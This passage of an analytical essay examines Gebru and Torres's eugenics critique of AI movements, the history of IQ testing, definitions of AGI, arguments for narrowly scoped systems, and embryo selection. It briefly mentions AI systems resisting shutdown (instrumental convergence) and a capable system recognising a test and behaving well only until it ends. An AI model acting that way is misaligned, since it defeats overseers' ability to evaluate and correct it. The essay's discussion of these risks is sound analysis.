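She still thinks debunkers expose an uncomfortable implication of disagreement. If equally clever and sincere people disagree with you because they grew up elsewhere, you have to suppose that you were lucky in your upbringing. That is easy to accept about evolution but harder to accept about morality. William Paley, who argued that nature showed signs of a designer, died before Darwin was born and would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. In moral disagreements, more evidence often changes nobody's mind.

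### What an idea does

Nietzsche and Foucault instead used the history of ideas to examine the effects of those ideas. On Srinivasan's reading, Nietzsche wanted to show that Christian morality held back exceptional people by praising humility and obedience, and that this helped explain why it had spread, but he cared little whether it was true. Foucault likewise asked which practices a way of thinking supports and whose power it serves. In a recent example, the historian Samuel Moyn argues that the language of human rights helped justify Western interventions from the 1970s and directed attention to minimum standards while inequality grew. People could still have human rights even if he is right.

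Gebru and Torres mostly make this kind of claim. DAIR says that attitudes inherited from eugenics lead people to build systems that harm marginalised groups. It does not argue that because eugenicists wanted superior beings, AGI is impossible, so the accusation of a genetic fallacy does not apply to this part of their case.

But a claim about what an idea does now needs evidence from the present. Nietzsche himself warned against assuming that something still serves its original purpose. The philosopher John Tasioulas, criticising Moyn, argued that we should not confuse human rights with imperfect attempts to fulfil them. AI safety researchers could similarly say that they are not to blame when a company misuses the word "safety". Srinivasan replies to Tasioulas that human rights language succeeded partly because it was useful to the powerful. To make the same reply about AI, critics would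 have to show that talk of safety spread because it suited the companies. It has suited some of them, but Andreessen's firm is helping to pay for a campaign against candidates who want strict AI laws.

### Three beliefs

The force of a debunking argument depends on the belief, and Gebru and Torres's history bears on at least three.

The belief that advanced AI could cause extinction is the hardest to debunk by its origins, because people outside the movements also saw the danger, decades before the Extropy Institute existed. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said we should expect thinking machines to "take control" at some stage. In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose. In 1965, I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

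They were not entirely independent, since Good had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war. Turing also referred to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, in which people destroy their machines because they fear the machines will replace them. Bentham's Bulldog is therefore not quite right to say that such arguments "do not originate in science fiction".

Surveys suggest that the worry is now common among AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This evidence is imperfect because Grace belongs to the rationalist community and most of the researchers she invited did not reply. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, which Severin Field published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about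 catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the safety field's name for Bostrom's argument that almost any machine would resist being switched off. Many of the experts must therefore have become concerned without learning one of the field's central ideas. But the least concerned experts also knew the least about such ideas, which may be because the ideas persuade people or because worried people read more about them.

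Researchers can test much of the argument for AI risk directly. For example, they can run experiments to find out whether training gives an AI system goals that its designers did not intend, and the results will not depend on who first raised the possibility.

The belief that future people matter greatly combines two claims. One is that if people are alive in 5,000 years, their interests count. Torres accepts this claim, which is much older than longtermism. In her reply to Torres's 2021 essays, Avital Balwit, who then worked at Bostrom's institute, points out that the Iroquois constitution provides for future generations and that Benjamin Franklin left money for American cities to use long after his death. Torres reprints her reply with a running commentary in *A harmful idea*, and says the Iroquois would "guffaw" if someone asked them to worry about 10⁵⁸ simulated people who might never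 exist.

The other claim is that it would be a terrible loss if those people never existed. Its supporters are a much narrower group, mostly philosophers influenced by utilitarianism. Henry Sidgwick had already argued in 1874 that a population should grow until its total happiness is as large as possible, so they did not get the idea from transhumanists. No experiment can confirm the claim, and able philosophers who know the arguments reject it, so longtermists should hold it with less confidence than ordinary factual beliefs. Their opponents need some humility too, because evolution gave us little inclination to care about people thousands of years away, whether or not they matter.

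Torres has a better argument against this claim, one that doesn't involve history. In Torres's example, Joey hides a bomb that will kill a million people in 1,000 years, and Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If both reduce total happiness by the same amount, a total utilitarian must consider the two acts equally bad. Torres thinks many moral theories would allow someone to torture Joey to stop the bomb, but that torturing Suzy would be out of the question.

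The belief that intelligence is one measurable thing is the most vulnerable of the three. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, describes how psychologists active in the American eugenics movement popularised it, and how some of them expected tests to confirm that educated white men belonged at the top. Researchers who badly want a particular answer may find it whether or not it is true, so the epistemic premise is plausible here. But Cave takes no position on the science, and says that the history does not discredit psychometrics as a whole. People with different motives have since studied the same question, and their data now matter more than the founders' prejudices.

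Giving up this belief would do little to reduce the fear of extinction. Good's machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and it could do so even if those activities had nothing in common and nobody could put them on a single scale.

### What people notice

The critics' best reply is that a community could be right about everything it studies and still have chosen badly what to study. Its origins may then be a clue to what it has overlooked, even though they refute nothing. Yung In Chae, writing on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, quotes the philosopher Brian Leiter as saying that if you arrived at your beliefs in the wrong way, this "ought to make you suspicious about them", and suspicion is a good reason to re-examine a belief.

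Cave suggests that people who prize intelligence worry about AI putting lawyers out of work, but might overlook that automated systems are more likely to harm people who are already poor or marginalised. They also hope that AI will solve climate change, and might overlook that this hope may make it easier to put off consuming less. Cave also suggests a reason for the fear of superintelligence. Affluent white men have long justified their position with Aristotle's argument that people with more reason should rule those with less, so a machine cleverer than they are would look to them like a new master.

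Cave presents much of this as hypothesis, and the evidence is uneven. A 2015 study by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues gives some support to his claim that the cult of brilliance keeps people out of computing. It found that academic fields whose members emphasise brilliance have fewer women and African Americans. His explanation of the fear of superintelligence is weaker. He suggests that people outside the elite might worry less, but American polls generally find that women are more worried about AI than men are.

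Funding can also affect which ideas get attention. In *A harmful idea*, Torres says effective altruists had $46.1 billion in committed funding (much of it from Bankman-Fried, whose share later vanished) and would not give any to people who questioned their framework. Torres adds that Balwit had a conflict of interest because she was defending her boss. This debunking argument against one person is a fair reason to check what she wrote. But her complaint that Torres cut short Bostrom's sentence about priorities is correct, as anyone can confirm by reading the original.

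Someone can question these priorities without relying on any theory about eugenics. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions about superintelligence get in the way of governing AI well. If they are right, a person who accepts that AI could be catastrophic might still do better to work on making companies accountable.

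### Guilt by association

Bentham's Bulldog asks whether having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would make you a eugenicist, and whether a donation from Thiel would make everyone at the Red Cross bad. The liberal philosopher John Rawls also showed some sympathy for eugenics, but few people would reject his theory of justice for that reason. In Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, David Wood similarly complains that using the acronym means attributing the worst features of some people to everyone who shares one of their beliefs.

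These are good replies to anyone who treats a link as proof of guilt. They do not answer Gebru and Torres's claim that discriminatory attitudes persist, which is about living people. A link can also be useful evidence when you know little else. If a tobacco company paid for a study of smoking, you have reason to read the methods carefully, though you might find nothing wrong with them.

Statistics is a useful test case because Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed many of its standard methods, were all eugenicists. The critics may find this comparison less absurd than their opponents do. DAIR recommends *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics*, a Nautilus article by the mathematician Aubrey Clayton. The biologist Jerry Coyne takes Clayton to mean that scientists should stop using the founders' tests. In *The ideologues* (2022), on Why Evolution Is True, he agrees that the founders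 made racist remarks but calls this conclusion "insane". Coyne is right that the remarks are no reason to give up the tests. Fisher's exact test, for example, correctly gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if two things are unrelated, whatever Fisher thought about race.

People can still use correct mathematics to support bad conclusions. Clayton (2024), in *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, describes a New York advertisement in which a crying toddler tells a teenage mother that he is twice as likely not to finish school "because you had me as a teen". Many teenage mothers were poor before they had children, so some of those children would have struggled anyway. *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, links racism to a related error, confusing what we can measure with what we want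 to know. Historians can help explain why eugenicists found such errors attractive, but you can spot the errors without knowing the history of eugenics.

Birth control is another test case. Margaret Sanger, who led the American campaign for it, sought the support of eugenicists and used some of their arguments. In 2019 Justice Clarence Thomas of the US Supreme Court used this history in an opinion about abortion, repeatedly citing a book by Adam Cohen. Cohen objected that Thomas was relying on "historical guilt-by-association". Longreads' *We Still Don’t Know How to Navigate the Cultural Legacy of Eugenics* (2019) says the important differences between abortion and eugenic sterilisation are who makes the decision and why. A woman who ends a pregnancy for her own reasons is in a very different position from Carrie Buck, whom the state of Virginia sterilised.

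The same two questions help a transhumanist who wants to change only their own body, but they are much more awkward for the AGI companies, whose executives are making a decision that could affect everyone. This is a serious objection to the companies, and it does not depend on any connection between their ideas and Galton's.

### The critics' ancestors

*The Great Idolatry*, which opposes the acronym, applies the genealogical method to the critics. It calls their outlook "R9PRESENTATIONALism", where "9P" stands for nine words beginning with P, and traces it to Jesuits, and later royalist Anglicans, who attacked Calvinists for believing in predestination and trusting scripture alone. They defended ritual, art and tradition, and warned that religious utopians would be worse tyrants than kings. In this account, conservatives used similar arguments against the Enlightenment after the French Revolution,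 artists and scholars later used them against industry and science, and activists brought them to the left in the 1960s. If this is right, Gebru and Torres's warnings about technological utopias repeat an argument that defenders of the monarchy once made against Puritans.

The essayist, who admits to not being an expert, calls this summary "hugely oversimplified". The summary names no books or teachers through which the Jesuits' arguments reached Gebru or Torres, whereas Dunér could trace Huxley's vocabulary from author to author, as far as More. People also have more recent reasons, such as Stalin, to fear utopians. The workers who labelled violent text for OpenAI earned very little, and finding a complete chain from the Jesuits to Gebru would not change that.

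The essay makes two better points. The first is that critics often call TESCREAL a religion as if that discredited it, although few of them object to religion in general. The second is that Gebru and Torres are selective about which earlier thinkers they discuss. According to the essay, their paper leaves Francis Bacon and William Godwin out of its account of transhumanism, and mentions Singer only once, to accuse him of advocating infanticide. Godwin speculated in 1793 that people might one day overcome death, almost thirty years before Galton was born. A historian who started with Godwin could give a very different but still accurate account of transhumanism.

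## Intelligence testing, AGI and the case for narrower systems

Gebru and Torres describe a second route from eugenics to AI that does not pass through Huxley and the transhumanists. According to Jaiswal, they trace the seven movements' preoccupation with IQ back to first-wave eugenicists. Some of their allies make a similar claim about AI as a whole. Bender (2026), the linguist who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper with Gebru, calls human intelligence "an ill-defined concept, based on race science". If she is right, efforts to build general intelligence start from a flawed concept.

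### Binet, Spearman and g

Galton tried to measure mental ability with tests of reaction time, hearing and coordination. The French psychologist Alfred Binet thought more complicated tasks would reveal more. His 1905 test, described in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), had 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits, and compared each child with others of the same age. Binet wanted to find children who needed extra help at school. He later protested against the "brutal pessimism" of people who thought a child's intelligence could never increase.

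The intelligence quotient came a few years later. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 12 ÷ 10 × 100 = 120. Psychologists have since given up mental age and now scale scores so that the average is 100. An IQ therefore only shows how someone compares with other people.

The idea that the tests measure one general ability comes from Charles Spearman, an English psychologist. In 1904 he reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Suppose that many people take four tests, and that their scores have these correlations (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one):

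| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

If you assign 0.9 to vocabulary, 0.8 to arithmetic, 0.7 to puzzles and 0.6 to memory, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their numbers. For vocabulary and arithmetic, it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The four tests behave as if they all measured the same hidden quantity, vocabulary most closely and memory least. Spearman called this quantity *g*, for general intelligence. Real scores never fit so neatly, but a common factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in a varied set of tests.

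But the hidden quantity may not exist, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. His argument can be applied to the same table. Imagine that the mind has 100 small processes, and that people's strength in one is uncorrelated with their strength in any other. The vocabulary test draws on 81 of them at random, arithmetic on 64, puzzles on 49 and memory on 36. Vocabulary and arithmetic would then share about 52 processes, and their correlation would be 52 ÷ √(81 × 64), or 0.72. The correlations for the other five pairs also match the table exactly. A statistician could therefore calculate a *g* for this imaginary mind, even though nothing in it is general intelligence.

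### Goddard, Terman and Shockley

Henry Goddard, who ran research at a New Jersey institution for people considered feeble-minded, brought Binet's test to the United States in 1908. He treated the scores as a measure of something fixed and inherited, and thought a single gene caused feeble-mindedness. He invented the word "moron" for adults whose mental age was between eight and twelve, and wanted to prevent them from having children. When his assistants tested small groups of immigrants at Ellis Island, mostly through interpreters, about four in five scored as feeble-minded. By the late 1920s Goddard had abandoned many of these views.

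Lewis Terman of Stanford University revised the test for Americans and published it as the Stanford-Binet in 1916. He predicted that testing would lead to "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness", and he later belonged to the Human Betterment Foundation, which promoted California's sterilisation programme. Virginia's case for sterilising Carrie Buck included a test finding that she had a mental age of nine.

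William Shockley revived these ideas at Stanford half a century later. He had shared a 1956 Nobel Prize for the transistor, and his semiconductor company in Mountain View trained the engineers who went on to found much of Silicon Valley. From the 1960s he campaigned against a supposed genetic decline in the population. He suggested that the government pay people who agreed to be sterilised $1,000 for each point their IQ was below 100.

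Gebru told the Truthdig audience that AI has always had "eugenicist undertones", and called California "the mecca of eugenics" in the twentieth century. The state's record supports the second remark, but the first needs evidence beyond a shared location. John McCarthy, who named the field of AI, taught at Stanford at the same time as Shockley, but Shockley did not work on AI. The goal in McCarthy's 1955 proposal was to build machines that behaved in ways people would call intelligent in a human, and the proposal did not use test scores.

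### What psychologists think now

Most psychologists accept that scores on different mental tests correlate, which is among the best-established findings in their field. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham looked for a general factor, *g*, in data from 31 non-Western countries and found one in nearly all their samples (2019). Legg and Hutter say that the tests give people fairly stable scores, and that the scores predict success at school. Many psychologists place *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities such as verbal or spatial reasoning below it.

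Researchers still disagree about what *g* is. Some think it reflects a real property of the brain, such as its speed. Others favour something like Thomson's account, or think that developing one skill makes it easier to develop others, as when a child who reads well learns history more easily. Researchers also dispute how much of intelligence the tests cover and how far the tests favour people from particular cultures. Average scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change, so upbringing and schooling clearly matter. None of the accepted findings explains why groups differ in their average scores.

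Bender's description is partly right. Goddard and Terman used intelligence tests for eugenics, but Binet designed them to help children, and the correlations appear regardless of who collects the data.

### A formula for machine intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote *Universal Intelligence* with Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who had supervised his doctorate. They wanted a definition that could apply to a person, a fly or a computer program. They collected definitions by psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula puts the sentence into mathematics:

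Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, which takes in everything that has happened so far and chooses what to do next.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game of chess. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
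- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and the last was chess. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. If it got the full reward there and nothing elsewhere, it would score about 0.001. A crude learning program that got half the reward in the two simpler environments and none at chess would score about 0.078, 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter consider this the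 right result, because the crude program can adapt and Deep Blue can't.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. The weights are also less objective than they look, because they depend on which programming language you use to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter thought this choice would make little difference, but Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that a contrived choice of language can give almost any agent a very high or very low score.

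Legg and Hutter's formula starts from the work of psychologists, including Arthur Jensen and Linda Gottfredson, who both defended genetic explanations of racial gaps in IQ. It also draws on intelligence tests, in which someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that intelligent people prefer simple explanations, so their formula gives more weight to simpler environments.

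But philosophers had recommended simple explanations for centuries before Binet. Legg and Hutter's formula includes neither IQ nor *g*, and would make as much sense if people's scores on different tests were unrelated. It also doesn't guarantee that humans score highest. Legg and Hutter say that our brains are quite specialised and that some learning algorithms might outscore us.

### The definition in "Sparks"

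In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and other researchers at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper's first version defined intelligence as a very general mental capability involving reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience, among other things. A few weeks later, Bjarnason (2023) noted in *Linda Gottfredson* that this wording came from a statement Gottfredson had drafted and published in the Wall Street Journal in 1994 to defend *The Bell Curve*. Legg and Hutter quote the same passage and call it a fairly mainstream view because 52 experts signed the statement. Gottfredson had asked 131 experts to sign, and 48 of them wrote back to decline.

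In Live Science's *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, say that they told Bubeck about the statement's context and that his team quickly removed the citation. They also say that the team "had no other source to cite" for a definition. This second claim is wrong, because Legg and Hutter's paper alone quotes 17 other definitions, including Binet's and one from the American Psychological Association.

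It was careless for a paper about AGI to take its definition of intelligence from a document written to defend *The Bell Curve*. But the experiments didn't depend on that definition. The researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in computer code and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.

### Does AGI depend on IQ?

Most definitions of AGI have little to do with IQ. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that could replace human brains in jobs such as running a factory or planning a battle. OpenAI's charter similarly refers to "economically valuable work". In December 2024, reporters found that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on an even more commercial definition, that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion in profits. That may be a terrible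 definition, but applying it doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

Some other definitions draw more on psychology. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He tests it with grids of coloured squares that closely resemble Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test from the 1930s. The clearest case is *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Bengio and many others. It defines AGI as matching the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of ten abilities from a modern descendant of Spearman's theory. On its scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

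Discussing this paper on their podcast, Hanna called the attempt to define and measure intelligence "a eugenic project at its root", and Bender said, "Scratch an AGI definition, find a eugenicist." Even here, the link to eugenics is weaker than they suggest. The overall score is an equally weighted average of scores for ten abilities. Someone who thought *g* was a statistical illusion could still calculate that average, and might find the ten separate scores more useful.

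*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, may assume that what they criticise is more uniform than it is. The warning seems right in the case of IQ.

Critics have a stronger case when they object to treating intelligence as a single scale. People who write about AGI often place a mouse, a human and a superintelligence at different points on one line, as if minds differed only in how much intelligence they had. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* disputes this picture, in which AI progresses steadily from narrow systems to human level and beyond. An AI system can far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that a child finds easy, so a single number summarizes it poorly. This objection does not depend on the fact that eugenicists used such numbers.

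### No specification, no adequate test

Gebru and Torres do not use this history in their argument about testing. They want researchers to replace undefined systems with "well-scoped" ones, designed for a stated task and setting.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Its specification covers adults, front-facing images and five models of X-ray machine, and requires the software to miss fewer than one collapsed lung in 1,000. A tester can collect 3,000 suitable X-rays at random from patients who had the condition. If the software detects the collapsed lung in all of them, it almost certainly meets the standard, because software that missed one in 1,000 would have less than a 5% chance of getting 3,000 right in a row. The tester also knows that the result does not cover children, so someone would have to test the software on children before a hospital used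 it for them.

Now suppose the company sells an assistant for any task. The tester might list 50 kinds of task, 20 languages and 10 kinds of user, which makes 10,000 combinations. Testing each as thoroughly as the X-ray software would take 30 million trials. A computer could run that many, but there would be three remaining problems:

- For many of the tasks, such as writing a business plan, there is no agreed right answer.
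- Averages conceal a lot. An assistant that failed every trial in ten of the combinations would still succeed 99.9% of the time.
- The list leaves out whatever people think of next.

Some AI safety researchers make the same argument. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a post by a researcher who used to work at an engineering firm. Everyone there knew exactly what each part should do, such as report a measurement every so many milliseconds with noise below a certain level. But nobody can say what an AGI that founded and ran companies ought to be doing at any given moment, because a company would want such a system precisely so that it could do things nobody had thought of. The post adds that any setting where people could safely test the system would be very different from the world where it would operate.

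In a 2024 *Science* paper, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and two colleagues argue that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. A capable enough system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. This problem goes further than Gebru and Torres's objection, because even a perfect specification would not solve it.

A narrow purpose makes a system's failures easier to find, but it does not make the system safe. The programs in *Gender Shades* had a single, clearly defined task and still worked much worse for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the error rates because everyone agreed on what the programs were for. In 2022 a drug company reported reversing a program that it normally used to avoid toxic molecules. Within six hours the program had generated 40,000 molecules that might be poisonous, including the nerve agent VX.

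### Six traps

The fullest case for giving up AGI as a goal is *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 others, including researchers at Google and Hugging Face. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and say that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one term for different goals | News reports that mention AGI as if everyone agreed on what it was |
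| Supercharging bad science | Vague ideas produce claims that nobody can refute | Describing a model's ability to connect objects with their context as "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a moral or political choice as a technical one | Legg and Hutter's universal measure |
| Goal lottery | Luck or money selects the goal | Competing for the top score on a popular test |
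| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions | Papers that praise "generality" without defining it |
| Normalized exclusion | Researchers leave out affected people and other disciplines | Photo software that confused Black people with gorillas, a fault that companies still hadn't properly fixed eight years later |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals instead of one, and give more communities and disciplines a say in choosing them. They consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. For example, Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of AGI, like those for self-driving cars, which rate how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that such work might avoid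 some of the traps. But they think people want AGI as a goal largely because it seems to unite the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the word now attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

Their paper is persuasive about the confusion but less so about its cause, since most of the traps also exist in areas unrelated to AGI. Researchers competed for top scores on image-recognition tests long before AGI was fashionable, and the gorilla mistake came from a photo-labelling program. To show that AGI makes matters worse, someone would have to compare projects that aim at it with similar projects that don't. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "the support and benefit of human beings" if the field needs a single goal, but that is even less specific than AGI.

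*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), whose four authors include LeCun, also argues for a goal other than AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans are not general either. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess only by human standards, since any modern chess program can beat him. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Musk have replied that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can, given enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of either.

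They would judge AI by how quickly it learns to outperform people at important tasks. Despite the word "specialization", this would not satisfy Gebru and Torres, because a system that could learn any important task would be as hard to specify as AGI.

### Who benefits from the goal

The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, focuses on who gains from the idea of AGI. In a 2025 critique, it calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because any sacrifice seems justified if AGI is about to arrive and will solve everything. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has said that people are not organised well enough to solve climate change, so it makes sense to build the data centres and hope that AI will solve it. AI Now says that earlier technological fixes at least had to come with an explanation of how they would work.

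It also argues that the prospect of AGI keeps investors interested, encourages governments to help AI companies instead of regulating them, and turns technologists into authorities on subjects they know little about. Nurses and teachers then have AI imposed on them, although they know best what would be useful in a hospital or a school. AI Now adds that warnings about extinction have a similar effect because they make the products sound more powerful than they are.

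The points about expertise and investment are good, and they would apply even if AGI were about to arrive. AI Now's argument that AGI is not about to arrive has aged badly. It cites a survey published in March 2025, in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and scholars who say that AI can only remix what people have already created. Since then, AI systems have solved well-known mathematics problems that people had tried and failed to solve.

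### Replies from defenders of general systems

The obvious reply to the case for narrower systems is that general models work, and more than a billion people use AI. Some researchers think AGI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by two philosophers and two other researchers, who say today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". If they are right, it is too late to stop aiming at AGI, and the question is what to do with it.

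The usefulness of general models doesn't answer the argument about testing. Mathematics helps the critics' case. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so it doesn't matter how the AI system found the proof. The proof checker serves as the specification that general models otherwise lack. No such checker exists for medical advice or a plan to reorganise a government department.

Developers can also test a general model one task at a time. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes can write a specification for that job and test the model against it, as it would with narrower software. This works well for organisations that control how people use the model. It works less well for a public chatbot, because users can ask for anything and someone could still misuse the abilities that the hospital doesn't need.

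Another reply is that people have no specification either, and no employer tests a new graduate on every task that might come up. But we have long experience of how people fail. A popular model can also repeat a mistake in millions of conversations before anyone notices, far more often than a bad employee could.

Some safety researchers don't defend general systems and want nearly what Gebru and Torres want. One is the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark. In the chapter *Engineering the future* of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he says that people can have most of the benefits of AI without AGI or superintelligence, as long as AI is required to "remain a human tool". He worries most about systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous all at once. He would therefore allow some general models that Gebru and Torres would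 not, such as one that answers questions but can't act on its own.

Gebru accuses this institute of distracting people from present harms. She and Aguirre disagree about why AGI is dangerous, but both could support a law that kept companies from building it.

### Who would enforce it?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues address other researchers, who can review papers more strictly, refuse to reward vague claims and spend public money on other goals. This might change what universities do, but it would have little effect on OpenAI or Google, which don't need a conference's approval to train a model.

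In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a legal limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. An agency could lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers prove that larger systems are safe. He also proposes that the law treat building highly general, capable and autonomous systems as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with explosives, so that developers would be liable for any harm even if they had been careful.

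Officials can measure computing, so they can limit it without having to define AGI. But such a limit restricts systems by size, regardless of how general they are. A huge model that only predicted the weather might exceed the limit, while a small chatbot with no particular purpose stayed well below it. The limit therefore suits Aguirre, who mainly fears very powerful systems, better than it suits Gebru and Torres, who also object to small unscoped systems.

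The proposal for narrower systems would be easier to enforce through rules about use. Regulators already approve medical software for a stated purpose, and a company that wants to sell it for a different one has to produce new evidence. Governments could extend this approach to hiring, policing and benefits, and public bodies could refuse to buy any system without a specification. These rules wouldn't need a treaty or an agreed theory of intelligence. But they also wouldn't stop a company from training a general model and using it privately, for example to do its own research, which is the use that most worries many safety researchers.

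Any country that acted alone would also worry about falling behind. AI Now says that both the Biden and Trump administrations did what they could to help American companies win the race to AGI. A government that believes it is in this race is unlikely to ban AGI, so supporters of narrower systems would first have to persuade it that AGI is not worth building or that its rivals would stop too.

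## Embryo selection and pronatalism

Couples using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can now pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence. This is probably the clearest current example for people who think the seven movements never gave up eugenics. In *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, Torres (2023) subtitled a series of articles on longtermism "New Names, Old Ideas". Some defenders of embryo selection accept the word "eugenics". They think the old movement was wrong because it used force and bad science, and that parents can seek a healthy, clever child without either.

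### Liberal eugenics and its critics

The philosopher Nicholas Agar introduced the term "liberal eugenics" in 1998. He would let parents choose a child's traits according to their own idea of a good life, unless the choice narrowed the child's future options. Parents may already try to raise a clever child by reading to her and finding a good school, so he sees no reason in principle to stop them from pursuing the same aim genetically.

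In 2001, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu argued that couples have a duty to select whichever of their possible children they expect to have the best life. In one of his examples, a woman with rubella will have a deaf and blind child if she conceives now, and a healthy one if she waits three months. Most people think she should wait. Conceiving now would not harm the first child, who would otherwise never exist, so the reason to wait must be that the second child's life would probably go better. Savulescu thinks the same reasoning applies to selecting for intelligence. He thinks others may try to persuade parents but not force them.

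The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *A not so new eugenics* that this restraint is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. Savulescu and his ally John Harris judge actions largely by their consequences, so if choosing a worse-off child is wrong and a fine would prevent it, they need a special reason to leave parents alone. Sparrow concludes that the gap between the new eugenics and the old "is not that large at all". Savulescu can reply that reproductive freedom is itself valuable. In 2002 he defended a deaf American couple who had deliberately used a deaf sperm donor, although he thought deafness was a disadvantage. But his theory supports this freedom only as long as the balance of consequences does, whereas Agar takes it as his starting point.

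Social pressure could also partly replace the coercion that states once used. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses companies of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Such competition can leave everyone worse off. If every family selected for height, no child would gain an advantage over classmates, but every mother would have gone through weeks of hormones and minor surgery. Selecting for intelligence is less purely competitive, since a clever doctor also helps her patients. Defenders reply that parents already feel pressure to hire tutors. Social pressure is very different from forced sterilisation, but it could build quickly. Bostrom, in *Genetic Interventions*, cites polls in which the share of Americans willing to use IVF for infertility rose from 18% in 1969 to 53% after the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

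Another objection is that access depends on wealth. D'Agostino (2026) writes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't. Scott Alexander answers this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* by arguing that new technologies usually get cheaper. Sequencing a genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and costs around $100 now. But he admits that IVF costs $15,000 in the United States and has barely become cheaper in 25 years. Free IVF, which Israel offers, would remove much of this problem, but the tests would still work best for people of European descent, who supplied most of the data. By one company's own figures, choosing from five embryos cuts the risk of diabetes by 47% for a European family and 29% for an African one.

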